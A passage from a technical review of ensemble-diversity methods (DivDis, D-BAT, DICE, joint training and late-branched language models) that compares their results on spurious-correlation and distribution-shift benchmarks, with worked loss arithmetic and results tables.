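*Diversify and Disambiguate* defends the midpoint on the grounds that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree everywhere but rely on the same features. If one model detects grass, a second that detects grass and reverses the answer adds nothing. Pagliardini and colleagues respond with a case where complete disagreement is right. If the unlabelled set contains only cows on sand and camels on grass, a model that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background give opposite answers on every image. The mutual information between their answers is then at its maximum, so penalizing it would drive the heads away from the correct pair.

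Both are right about their own examples, because the answer depends on the conflict rate, which is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the intended and spurious features imply different labels. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* for a problem where the inputs are points in a square. A point's horizontal position determines its true label, and its vertical position implies the same label in the training data. They fixed the first model to the vertical rule and worked out which straight boundary each penalty would favour for the second.

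At a conflict rate of 1, D-BAT recovers the true rule, while the mutual information penalty gives a diagonal boundary that blends the two features. At a conflict rate of ½, the mutual information penalty recovers the true rule, but D-BAT's penalty favours the exact reverse of the first rule. That reversed rule would get every training label wrong, so the penalty works against the labelled loss. Each penalty therefore relies on an assumption about the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues saw accuracy on image collages fall by up to 30 points when the assumption did not hold.

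### Results when the labels cannot separate the features

Both methods appeared in early 2022 and at the same conference in 2023, and both were tested on image and text classifiers that are small by current standards. The DivDis paper created complete spurious correlation by deleting from existing data sets every training example in which the two features conflicted. In Waterbirds, for instance, each image shows a waterbird or a landbird pasted onto a water or land background, and the training set kept only the matching pairs. The unlabelled data still contained all four combinations of bird and background.

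The table reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model is least accurate. It compares DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels for choosing between them, with ordinary training and with Group DRO, a method that puts extra weight on the group with the highest loss. In the CelebA rows, which use photographs of faces, the first attribute is the label and the second is the spurious feature. MultiNLI is a text task in which negation words such as "never" are correlated with the label.

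| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| MultiNLI | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |
| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractive, smiling | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA: heavy make-up, big lips | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |

The gains are large partly because Group DRO was a weak baseline here. It works by giving more weight to conflicting examples in the training data, and there were none. It also had no access to the unlabelled images. A fairer comparison gave other methods labels from the new setting. On Waterbirds and one of the CelebA tasks, DivDis with 4 labels outperformed two methods that trained on 128, one of which retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network.

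In the wavy hair task, DivDis did worse than ordinary training, which already did fairly well. This is the risk of pushing all the heads apart from the start, because when the easy rule is mostly right, no head may learn it cleanly.

D-BAT achieved similar gains with two models. In one test, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training and a random colour at test time. An ordinarily trained model scored 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the better D-BAT model scored 90.2%. In another test, each image showed a digit above a coat or dress, and only the clothing mattered at test time. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 94.8%. With cars and trucks in place of clothing, it rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images paired the digits with other things, such as frogs and cats.

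On the four-picture collages, DivDis with four heads averaged 73.5% across the four test sets, about the same as eight separate networks trained with the gradient penalty (73.7%). Unlike the gradient penalty, DivDis needed unlabelled collages with the pictures mixed at random. It scored only 53.4% on vehicles, barely above chance, so four heads did not find all four features. But when the width and height of the collages were doubled, the gradient penalty with 8 or 16 models fell to about 50% on everything but the handwritten digits, while DivDis still scored 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothes.

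### Results on less extreme shifts

In most real data, the spurious feature sometimes mismatches the label in training too, which makes the advantage of disagreement smaller. In the original version of Waterbirds, 95% of training birds are on the matching background. When each method's settings were chosen using validation data labelled with every bird's background, DivDis achieved a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, against 86.7% for JTT, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. Without those background labels, DivDis fell to 81.0% and JTT to 62.5%. On the original CelebA task, DivDis scored 55.0% with or without the equivalent labels, well below JTT's best of 81.1%.

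On the chest X-rays, DivDis raised AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and left it almost unchanged for those with one. The gain is small for the example that motivates the method, and the researchers had sampled the unlabelled set so that half of the images showed drains.

Both methods did well on Camelyon17, a task that involves detecting tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. DivDis scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. D-BAT scored 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital. With images from the validation hospital, which DivDis used, D-BAT scored 88.8%. Given the variation between runs, this is too close to DivDis's score to tell which method is better.

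The penalty weight in D-BAT's tumour experiment was 10⁻⁶. Pagliardini and colleagues chose such small weights for large networks, which can easily disagree in meaningless ways, and for unlabelled data close to the training data, where strong disagreement would force the second model to make errors. But at that weight, the penalty can push a prediction only about a millionth as hard as a misclassified training image does, so it is uncertain how much of the gain over ordinary training's score of 80.3% comes from disagreement itself.

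### A better member or a better average

A penalty can help by producing one good member or by improving the average of all the members. The argument from ambiguous labels supports only the first benefit. Suppose one member has learned the intended rule and is right on every test input, while another has learned the spurious rule and is right on half. If both are equally confident, their average is right on the half where they agree and tied on the rest, so it scores 75% if ties break at random. If the second member is more confident, as it may well be when its feature is easier to detect, the average scores 50%.

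Pagliardini and colleagues reported both numbers on three natural data sets, using ensembles of two models and unlabelled data from the test setting. One of the data sets, Office-Home, tests whether models trained on clip art and product pictures can classify everyday objects in photographs.

| Data set | Single ordinary model | Better D-BAT model | Average of two ordinary models | Average of two D-BAT models |
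|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.9 | 91.9 |

On Office-Home, averaging added 1.6 points with or without the penalty. The penalty added 0.7 points with or without averaging, which is within the noise for single models. On the other two data sets, the penalty produced one member that was better than its partner, and averaging the two scored 1.2 points lower than using the better member alone. These averages still beat those of ordinary models, so the penalty helped even without selecting the better member. Selecting it required labelled validation data, which for Waterbirds came from the same distribution as the test data.

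Using labels to choose the best member of an ensemble helps little if none of the members is good. On Waterbirds with complete spurious correlation, the average of two independently trained networks had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Choosing the better of the two with labels, as DivDis does, raised this only to 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis. Two networks trained with a gradient penalty averaged 33.4%, although that method usually needs many more members. Nearly all of DivDis's advantage here came from training a good head, which the labels could then identify.

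Some ambiguous tasks produce useful variety without a penalty. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a later project by the lead developer of DivDis, kept that method's selection stage but dropped its diversity penalty. The experiments mainly used reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers gave one network 100 heads, added a different fixed random function to each head's output, and weighted the heads by their accuracy on a few labelled comparisons. On a benchmark of such comparisons, the original model scored 88.4% and an equal average of the heads scored 87.1%. Weights based on ten labels per test set raised the heads' score to 89.7%. The best possible weights, chosen using the test answers, would have given 93.1%.

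The same procedure did not improve on equal weighting on four data sets with other kinds of shift, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Lee and colleagues suspect that none of the heads had learned what those tasks required. The training data already reflect differences in people's preferences, but a rule that ordinary training ignores must come from another source.

It is less clear whether disagreement penalties can supply such rules at a larger scale. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, applied both penalties to ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained the last two layers of five pretrained networks together, using drawings and other renderings of the same objects as unlabelled data. With either penalty, the five members rarely disagreed on slightly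 corrupted photographs, giving an average of 1.04 different answers per image, compared with 1.09 for independently trained members.

Rubinstein and colleagues' own variant instead makes members disagree on training images that are hard for the ensemble. Its averaged prediction reached 48.7% accuracy on the renderings, against 44.7% for a single model, but its best member was no better than those of the strongest alternatives. In the ImageNet tests, when they picked the best of five members for each test set, networks trained independently with varied settings beat both DivDis and D-BAT. Yunis also concentrated on difficult examples, but with language models, and found either the same solutions as in a randomly seeded ensemble or new spurious correlations.

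## The case for strong members trained independently

Picking the best member of an ensemble requires labelled data from the new setting, and most engineers average the members' predictions instead. For averaging, sceptics of diversity penalties recommend independently training the most accurate networks available and accepting whatever diversity the random seeds provide.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) make this case most bluntly in *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity*, writing that encouraging diversity during training "almost always yields worse ensembles". In their larger study, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, however, the effect depends on network size, and small networks usually benefit.

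### What the penalties did to 574 ensembles

For the larger study, Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles, mostly to classify images. The data sets ranged from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to ImageNet. Some of the networks were small by modern standards, and others were of the size that engineers normally use. The members of each ensemble trained together on a version of the usual template that subtracts a diversity term instead of adding a similarity term:

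training loss = mean member loss − λ × diversity

The researchers tried four measures of diversity, all of which compare members' predictions, including the Jensen gap, the variance of the members' probabilities and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, where entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes.

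The study tested negative values of λ as well as positive ones. Negative values penalize disagreement between members and so pull their predictions together. These runs are a useful check because, if diversity is what an ensemble most needs, suppressing it should clearly harm the ensemble.

Encouraging diversity improved roughly three quarters of the small-network ensembles (73% of 86 according to the paper's text, 66 of 85 according to one of its tables), as the older theory of ensembles would predict. It made 61% of the 134 large-network ensembles worse and caused no significant change in another 29%, so only about one in ten improved. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.49% without a penalty to 71.10% with a weak one and 70.16% with a stronger one.

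Discouraging diversity in ensembles of large networks was often harmless and sometimes helped. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such ensembles perform worse because their members disagree too little.

The pattern was similar on CIFAR10.1, a second test set that other researchers collected by the same procedure as CIFAR-10. Networks make more mistakes on it than on the original test images, although the two sets look much alike. If training members to disagree helped them classify unfamiliar images, some of the benefit should have appeared there.

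These are percentages of training runs, some of which used stronger penalties than a careful engineer would choose. They therefore overstate the harm to anyone who tunes λ on validation data, because they can always fall back on λ = 0. But the percentages also suggest that with large networks the search would usually select λ = 0, after a good deal of computation.

### Why confident members have little room to differ

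Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the members' confidence. A large network gives most images a probability close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the rest, so its predictions lie near the corners of the set of possible predictions, which has one corner for each class. If two members' predictions are both near the correct corner, at least one must move away from it for them to differ much.

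Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.98. Each has a loss of −ln 0.98, or 0.02, and so does the ensemble that averages their predictions. If a penalty lowers one member's probability to 0.60, the average falls to 0.79. The Jensen gap, which the penalty is meant to increase, rises from 0 to 0.03. But the ensemble's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.24, because the mean member loss rises by 0.25, about eight times as much as the gap.

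In regression, by contrast, members can move apart without changing their average. Two members that both predict 10 can move to 8 and 12. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a member at 0.98 can rise by only 0.02 to offset a partner's fall. The furthest the pair can spread while still averaging 0.98 is 0.96 and 1.00, which gives a Jensen gap of just 0.0002. Two less confident members, both at 0.50, can move to 0.20 and 0.80, which gives a gap of 0.22 without changing the ensemble's prediction.

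The penalty can also make the ensemble's answer wrong. In the first example, the ensemble still gives the right answer, but with less confidence. If the penalty pushes the second member's probability for the correct class down to 0.01, the average is 0.495, and in a two-class task the ensemble picks the wrong class. The fall in ImageNet accuracy shows that some answers did change, and that more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

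Disagreement is much more valuable when both members are wrong:

| Probabilities for the true class | Mean member loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.98 and 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 3.91 |
| 0.02 and 0.60 | 2.21 | 1.04 | 1.17 |

The same penalty can therefore help weak networks and harm strong ones, because its effect depends on how often the members are wrong to begin with. For example, a penalty might move one member of every pair to a probability of 0.60 on the correct class, whether the pair started at 0.98 or at 0.02. If the pairs start out wrong on 20% of images, the ensemble's average loss falls from 0.80 to 0.42. If they start out wrong on 5%, it rises from 0.21 to 0.28. At an error rate of about 7%, the average loss doesn't change. This arithmetic overstates the penalty's benefit, because a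 member that leaves one wrong answer often moves to another.

A penalty would do better if it acted only on mistakes. The variance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence don't depend on the correct label, so they encourage disagreement wherever training can produce it. The Jensen gap depends on the label and grows much more on errors, as the table shows. But large networks eventually classify nearly all their training images correctly, so these penalties have few errors to act on.

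To see where the penalty adds disagreement, Abe and colleagues took the test images on which a penalised ensemble's members disagree and measured how often an ensemble trained without the penalty classified them correctly. If that accuracy is low, the disagreement falls mostly on images that the ensemble would have got wrong anyway, where there is little to lose. With large networks, much of the added diversity fell on images that the ordinary ensemble classified correctly, so the penalty disturbed correct answers.

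Two further experiments test the explanation by reducing confidence in the predictions. One used regression, where predictions have no upper limit. Encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 regression ensembles, which is consistent with the explanation, though the sample is small compared with the hundreds of classifiers.

The other experiment used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 1, such as 0.9, and shares the remainder among the other classes. Smoothing reduced the harm, but the trend remained. Perhaps the smoothed networks were still confident enough for the mechanism to apply, or perhaps confidence is only part of the cause. Another possible cause is learner collusion, in which members that train together produce diversity that does not help on new data.

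### The opportunity cost of diversity

The methods described so far make ensemble members more diverse but less accurate. An engineer can avoid this loss of accuracy by training different kinds of network separately, without a diversity penalty, and averaging their predictions. In their second study, Abe and colleagues examined more than 1,000 ensembles built this way from models with various architectures and training procedures.

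Mixing different kinds of model helped somewhat, but using larger models helped much more. The larger models also tended to be less diverse, so choosing an ensemble by its diversity would often have meant choosing the worse one. Abe and colleagues describe this as an opportunity cost, because effort spent on finding diverse members can't go into finding better ones.

An ensemble's loss is the mean loss of its members minus the Jensen gap, so stronger members can make up for lower diversity. For example, a diverse set of small networks with a mean loss of 0.65 and a gap of 0.14 would have an ensemble loss of 0.51. A set of larger networks with a mean loss of 0.40 would have a lower ensemble loss, 0.35, even if its gap were only 0.05. The gap can never exceed the mean member loss, so it has to shrink as that loss approaches zero. A falling gap may therefore just be a sign that the members are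 improving.

This argument assumes that a better network is available. Someone already using the largest model their budget allows may not have one, and a mixture of equally accurate architectures could improve their results with little extra compute. Larger networks also take more compute to train and run. The second study shows that capacity usually matters more than variety, but it doesn't show that variety is useless at a fixed budget.

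In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) give a mathematical reason why capacity can replace an ensemble. They study random feature regressors, which are networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values while only the last layer learns. When each member has more random features than there are training examples, every member can fit the training set exactly. The members then differ only in their predictions on other inputs, because each drew different features. Dern and colleagues prove that averaging over infinitely many members removes these differences and gives exactly the prediction of one infinitely wide network.

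The result is exact when training includes no penalty on the size of the weights, and approximate when the penalty is small. In the finite version, with high probability, an ensemble makes nearly the same predictions as one network with the same total number of parameters. When D is smaller than N, the members cannot fit all the data. Averaging then acts as regularisation, limiting how closely the model follows the training data, and the ensemble can outperform its members in a way that extra width would not reproduce. That may be why techniques that reliably help ensembles of small, simple models so often help less than expected with large ones.

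Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 such models trained on six data points and could see no difference between the average and the infinitely wide model. The theorem does not directly cover ordinary neural networks, because they learn their features as well as their last layer. But when the researchers trained ordinary networks to predict California house prices from 12,000 examples, the difference between an ensemble and one very large network again shrank as the members grew, though less sharply than for random features.

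If one large network can match an ensemble, that weakens the case for ensembles as well as for penalties. Results from language models are mixed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that, with a fixed amount of text, independently trained models averaged together could beat any single larger model. But in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found that most of the ensembles they tested lost to a larger model on the same budget.

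### How strong should each member be?

Choosing members only for their individual strength can also make an ensemble slightly worse than it could be. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) note that engineers usually choose training settings for one network and reuse them for every member. Those settings minimise the mean member loss, but the ensemble's loss also depends on how much the members' predictions differ.

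They tested this with weight decay, a common form of regularisation that keeps a network's weights small. On four classification tasks, they chose its strength first by the average loss of single networks and then by the loss of the ensemble. In three of the four, the strength chosen for the ensemble was lower. Choosing for the ensemble cut the error rate from 19.2% to 18.5% on graphs of chemical compounds and from 3.31% to 3.16% on a large table of land-cover data. On CIFAR-10 the error rate did not improve (4.09% against 4.12%), though the ensemble's probabilities became slightly more reliable. On news articles, both methods led to the same setting.

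Training all the members until the ensemble's loss stopped improving gave a more consistent gain. The resulting ensemble was better than one in which each network stopped when its own validation loss stopped improving. The longer training makes the individual members overconfident and raises their losses, but it still improves their average.

The measurements do not support diversity as the explanation for this. With the longer training, diversity fell on the land-cover data, rose on the news articles and hardly changed on the other two tasks. So it seems better to judge the settings by the ensemble's loss than to aim for either strong members or diverse ones. None of this requires a diversity penalty, since the members still train independently. The changes in error were all small.

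### Accuracy after the data shift

Diversity might justify a small loss of accuracy on familiar data if it made an ensemble more reliable on unfamiliar data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ordinary deep ensembles have this advantage.

Earlier researchers plotted many networks' accuracy on a shifted (OOD) test set against their accuracy on a standard one and found that the points fell close to a line, so a network's standard accuracy predicts its OOD accuracy quite well. A model has "effective robustness" if it lies above the line, meaning it does better on the shifted data than its standard accuracy would predict.

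Abe and colleagues fitted the line to results from 137 networks for CIFAR-10, covering 32 architectures, and 78 for ImageNet. They then added ensembles, each made of four networks with the same architecture, differing only in random seed. The shifted test sets included new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, photographs from a different source, and images with artificial blur, fog or noise.

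The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. When the researchers fitted separate lines to the two groups, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. Ensembles did better than their members on shifted images, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary images predicted. The researchers then built more varied ensembles by drawing four networks at random from groups with similar accuracy, so one ensemble could contain several architectures. These ensembles also showed no effective robustness.

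A closer comparison tested an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks against a single network of the same depth and four times the width. The two performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR10.1, and they improved on the same images. The ensemble's improvement over a single ResNet-18 on each image correlated with the wide network's improvement at 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal quality. The ensemble's members evidently disagreed most on the images where a bigger network would have helped.

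The study also found that disagreement between members, often read as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but each member was also less certain about the shifted images. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same in both sets.

Abe and colleagues dispute the belief that diversity protects against distribution shift in some way that accuracy does not, but they do not advise against using deep ensembles. They call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

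Higher accuracy on the original distribution does not always come with higher accuracy on a shifted one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colours usually matched their labels in training but matched them less often at test time. The relation disappeared when some training labels were wrong and the networks learned to fit even those. It held when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong ones. Wrong labels and spurious features are both common in real data, so the results on standard photograph collections may not carry over to every shift.

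Stronger members also cannot help when more than one feature predicts the training labels. On Teney and colleagues' four-picture collages, independently trained networks already did almost perfectly using only the handwritten digit, so a stronger network would probably not have learned to use the other pictures.

### Penalties and uses that the studies left out

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe and colleagues tested four penalties that all act on predictions, and judged each ensemble by its averaged prediction. They did not test penalties on input gradients, features or weights. The confident-prediction argument does not apply directly to those penalties, because members can differ in all three properties while making the same confident prediction. Such penalties can still fail for other reasons, or have almost no effect, as in Trinh and colleagues' test of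 the gradient penalty.

They also did not test selecting one member from a diverse set, which is how DivDis works. With the two members at 0.98 and 0.60, the weaker one affects the average on every image, but a person who keeps the first and discards the second still has a loss of 0.02. A failed alternative then mainly wastes the computation used to train it, plus the few labels needed to reject it.

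## Can diversity be added without making members worse?

A method lowers the ensemble's loss only if it raises the Jensen gap by more than it raises the mean member loss. Abe and colleagues found that penalties on predictions usually harm large networks more than the added disagreement helps the ensemble. Their result leaves open whether adding diversity always weakens the members or does so only when it comes from these penalties.

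### Errors that cancel on the training data

Joint training directly minimises the loss of an ensemble's averaged prediction, which is the loss engineers judge the ensemble by. It is equivalent to using the Jensen gap as the diversity term with λ = 1. Jeffares and colleagues compared joint and independent training on ImageNet, using eight network designs in ensembles of three to ten members. Independent training gave higher accuracy in every comparison, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. For example, five independently trained ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy, against 62.7% for five trained jointly.

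Their explanation is learner collusion, in which members make opposite errors that raise their apparent diversity and cancel in the average. Suppose two members share the same underlying prediction f for a target t, but one adds an offset b and the other subtracts it. Then

mean member loss = (f − t)² + b²

spread = b²

ensemble loss = (f − t)²

The two members that predicted 8 and 14 for a target of 10 could be copies of a single model that predicts 11, with 3 subtracted from one copy's output and 3 added to the other's. Their spread (variance) is 9, but their average is still 11, so the ensemble is no better than the single model.

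With a penalty weight of λ, the training loss is (f − t)² + (1 − λ)b². Independent training (λ = 0) shrinks the offset b towards zero. Raising λ weakens this effect, and at λ = 1 the offset no longer changes the loss.

Jeffares and colleagues also show why the trouble appears suddenly. In regression, training with the penalised loss is equivalent to training each member separately on a shifted target, t − α(f̄ − t), where λ = 1 − 1/(1 + α)². If the ensemble predicts 11 for a target of 10, each member's new target is 9 at λ = 0.75 and 1 at λ = 0.99.

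In classification, joint training also corrects weak members less than independent training does. Let pᵢ be the probability that member i gives to the correct class. Jeffares and colleagues derive the size of the gradient signal that raises the member's score for that class, which is (1 − pᵢ)/M in independent training and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(p₁ + … + p_M) in joint training. For two members at 0.90 and 0.05, joint training cuts the weaker member's signal from 0.475 to 0.05. The weaker member can then stay weak while the ensemble relies mostly on the other. Earlier researchers had noticed that members of jointly trained ensembles performed very unevenly, which Jeffares and colleagues regard as a symptom of collusion.

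To test for collusion, they trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on regression tasks, such as predicting the age of shellfish, and varied λ from 0 to 1. Spread stayed low over most of the range, then rose sharply near λ = 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error. Subtracting each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged, removed around half of the spread at λ = 1. Deleting random members after training did little harm at low λ but greatly increased the error near λ = 1, as expected if members relied on each other's errors to cancel.

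The other half of the spread could be genuine diversity or could come from offsets that vary between examples. Large offsets do not always hurt performance. In predicting the popularity of Facebook posts, spread rose as usual but test error barely changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single feature held almost all the useful information, so the members had no genuine diversity to lose. On other tasks, the harm seems to come from false diversity replacing genuine diversity.

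On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) levelled off early for independently trained members but reached a much higher level for jointly trained ones. Joint training also reduced the training loss more slowly, because the members first moved apart and only later became accurate. The CIFAR runs continued well past the point of best performance, so they exaggerate the harm in practice. However, the ImageNet runs stopped early and still showed a large loss of accuracy.

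One attempted remedy was to leave out a random 20% to 60% of the members from each training batch, so that no member depended on a partner to cancel its errors. The spread fell, but each member learned from fewer batches and became weaker, and the ensemble gained nothing overall.

Collusion explains the failure of joint training better than it explains the harm from weak penalties. Jeffares and colleagues saw collusion mainly near λ = 1, and their ensembles of small convolutional networks had the lowest test loss at intermediate values of λ. On ImageNet, Abe and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly even with a weak penalty.

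### A test on language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used small language models that predict text one byte at a time to test whether a penalty could restore the diversity lost through late branching. Late branching saves compute when making an ensemble by training one model most of the way, copying it, and then training both copies on the remaining data in different orders.

The researchers trained each model on 200 bytes of text per parameter and made the copy after 125 bytes per parameter. The two models therefore shared 62.5% of their training, which saved about 31% of the work of training two separate models. But late-branched pairs lost most of their diversity, with only 25% to 38% of the spread of pairs trained from different seeds across six model sizes.

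In the penalty experiment, the original model, or parent, continued with ordinary training. The copy, or branch, minimised

branch loss − 2λ × spread

where the spread is −log Σ √(p_parent × p_branch), summed over the possible next bytes and averaged over the training text. The sum is 1 when the two predictions are identical and falls as they diverge. This spread equals the Jensen gap for an ensemble that averages log-probabilities and rescales the result to sum to 1. The factor of 2 means that, at λ = 1, the branch directly minimises the loss of this combined prediction.

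This objective can reward a worse prediction. Suppose the next letter is "e" 80% of the time, but the parent gives it a probability of 90%. The combined prediction is best when the branch assigns 64%, because √(0.90 × 0.64) and √(0.10 × 0.36) are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 80% to 20%. The branch's own prediction would be better at 80%. This resembles collusion, except that only one member adjusts, and it helps on new text only if the branch can predict the parent's errors there.

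The researchers first varied λ with a model of 2.76 million parameters. The table gives results in bits per byte of held-out text. The last two columns show the pair's loss when the system averages log-probabilities and when it averages probabilities, as most ensembles do.

| Pair | Mean member loss | Spread | Loss, log-probabilities averaged | Loss, probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
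| Late branch, λ = 0 | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 | 1.5348 |
| Late branch, λ = 0.25 | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 | 1.5345 |
| Late branch, λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 | 1.5341 |
| Late branch, λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 | 1.5360 |
| Independent seeds | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 | 1.5142 |

When log-probabilities were averaged, a moderate penalty (λ = 0.5) lowered the combined loss slightly, by 0.0009. Independent seeds lowered it by 0.0228, about 24 times as much.

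The last row also shows that diversity can increase without making the members worse. The independent pair had four times the spread of the ordinary late branch and the same mean member loss, but it needed about 45% more training computation because the two models shared none of their training.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then fixed λ at 1 and tested four sizes, from 2.76 to 50.68 million parameters. Changes are in thousandths of a bit per byte, relative to a late branch without the penalty:

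| Parameters (millions) | Spread multiplied by | Rise in spread | Rise in mean member loss | Share of added spread offset | Change in loss, log-probabilities averaged | Change in loss, probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.76 | 2.72 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 94% | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| 6.46 | 2.55 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 93% | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| 21.44 | 2.38 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 106% | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| 50.68 | 2.30 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 95% | −0.4 | +0.8 |

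The penalty added spread but also raised member loss, which offset nearly all of the gain and slightly outweighed it at 21.44 million parameters. When probabilities were averaged, the penalised pair did worse at every size, perhaps partly because the penalty targets the other kind of average. Independent seeds had more spread and a lower combined loss throughout.

Each size had only one parent and one order of the remaining data. Losses for ordinary parents that should have matched differed by up to 0.26 thousandths between runs, so the small improvements and declines in the combined prediction may be noise, though the large rise in member loss is much clearer. The tests on larger models did not include λ = 0.5, the best setting for log-averaging in the first test. The penalty began only after the two models had learned most of what they knew together, so the result may not apply to members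 trained with a penalty from the start.

### Penalising only what the label does not require

DICE, which Rame and Cord designed, compares members' features instead of their predictions, and uses the class label to decide which similarities to allow.

It penalises the conditional mutual information I(Z₁; Z₂ | Y), where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two members' features and Y is the class. This is the mutual information between the features among images of each class, averaged over the classes and weighted by their frequency. It is zero when, once the class is known, one member's features reveal nothing more about the other's.

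Suppose a set of photographs is half cows and half camels, with half of each animal on grass and half on sand. If both members' features record only the animal, their ordinary mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69, but their conditional mutual information is zero. A penalty on ordinary mutual information would discourage both members from recognising the animal, while DICE's penalty on conditional mutual information would not. If both also record the background, the conditional mutual information rises to 0.69. It returns to zero if one of them stops recording the background.

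Conditioning on the class also limits what DICE can remove. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the class already determines the background. Both members could then rely entirely on the background and still have zero conditional mutual information. DICE therefore does not protect against complete spurious correlation, the case that Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty and DivDis were designed to handle.

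Real features consist of many continuous numbers, so nobody can simply count how often each combination occurs. DICE instead estimates the conditional mutual information with an extra network, called a discriminator:

1. Take the two members' features for the same image, together with its class.
2. For comparison, take one member's features for an image and the other member's features for a different image of the same class.
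3. Train the discriminator to output the probability w that a pair of features came from the same image.
4. Average ln[w/(1 − w)] over the pairs that did come from the same image, and train the members to reduce this average.

If the two members share only information about the class, the discriminator cannot tell whether a pair comes from one image or from two images of that class. Its best output is then w = 0.5, which contributes ln 1 = 0. If both members also record an unusual background, the discriminator can recognise pairs from the same image, and an output of w = 0.8, for example, contributes ln 4 = 1.39. The method is adversarial because the discriminator learns to detect shared details while the members learn to remove them.

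The full estimation formula has a second term, based on the pairs from different images. Rame and Cord left it out of the members' loss because it would create false correlations between those images and did not increase diversity in practice.

Each DICE member also has an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the features and pulls them towards a learned average for the class, so the member discards details that don't help identify the class. Without the bottleneck, the adversarial training was unstable. But the bottleneck acts on each member separately and can improve accuracy even without a diversity penalty, so a fair test has to separate their effects.

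Rame and Cord ran this comparison on CIFAR-100. "Branches" are members that share their early layers. The table shows the ensemble's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Ensemble | Independent | Bottleneck only | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 branches, ResNet-32 | 76.71 | 76.98 | 77.51 |
| 3 branches, ResNet-110 | 80.54 | 81.08 | 81.67 |
| 3 separate networks, WRN-28-2 | 80.01 | 80.38 | 80.55 |

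For the branches, the diversity term added 0.5 to 0.6 points to the gain from the bottleneck, more than the typical variation between runs. For the separate networks, it added only 0.17 points, which is within that variation, and most of the gain came from the bottleneck. The penalty may help more when members share layers and so start out more alike.

In another test on CIFAR-100, five separate networks trained with DICE matched the accuracy of seven trained independently. Using fewer networks would save computation on each prediction, though the underlying difference in accuracy is small. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, from 94.75% to 95.01% with four ResNet-32 branches and from 95.62% to 95.74% with three ResNet-110 branches.

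DICE reduces the harm that diversity does to individual members but does not eliminate it. On validation data, the best penalty weight was 0.2, and a weight of 0.6 produced too much diversity. Rame and Cord also tested an earlier method, adaptive diversity promoting, which separates members' probabilities only for classes other than those they predict. It raised the accuracy of the four ResNet-32 branches to 77.21% but made the individual members worse, and it did not improve the three separate networks.

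### Moving apart only where the loss allows it

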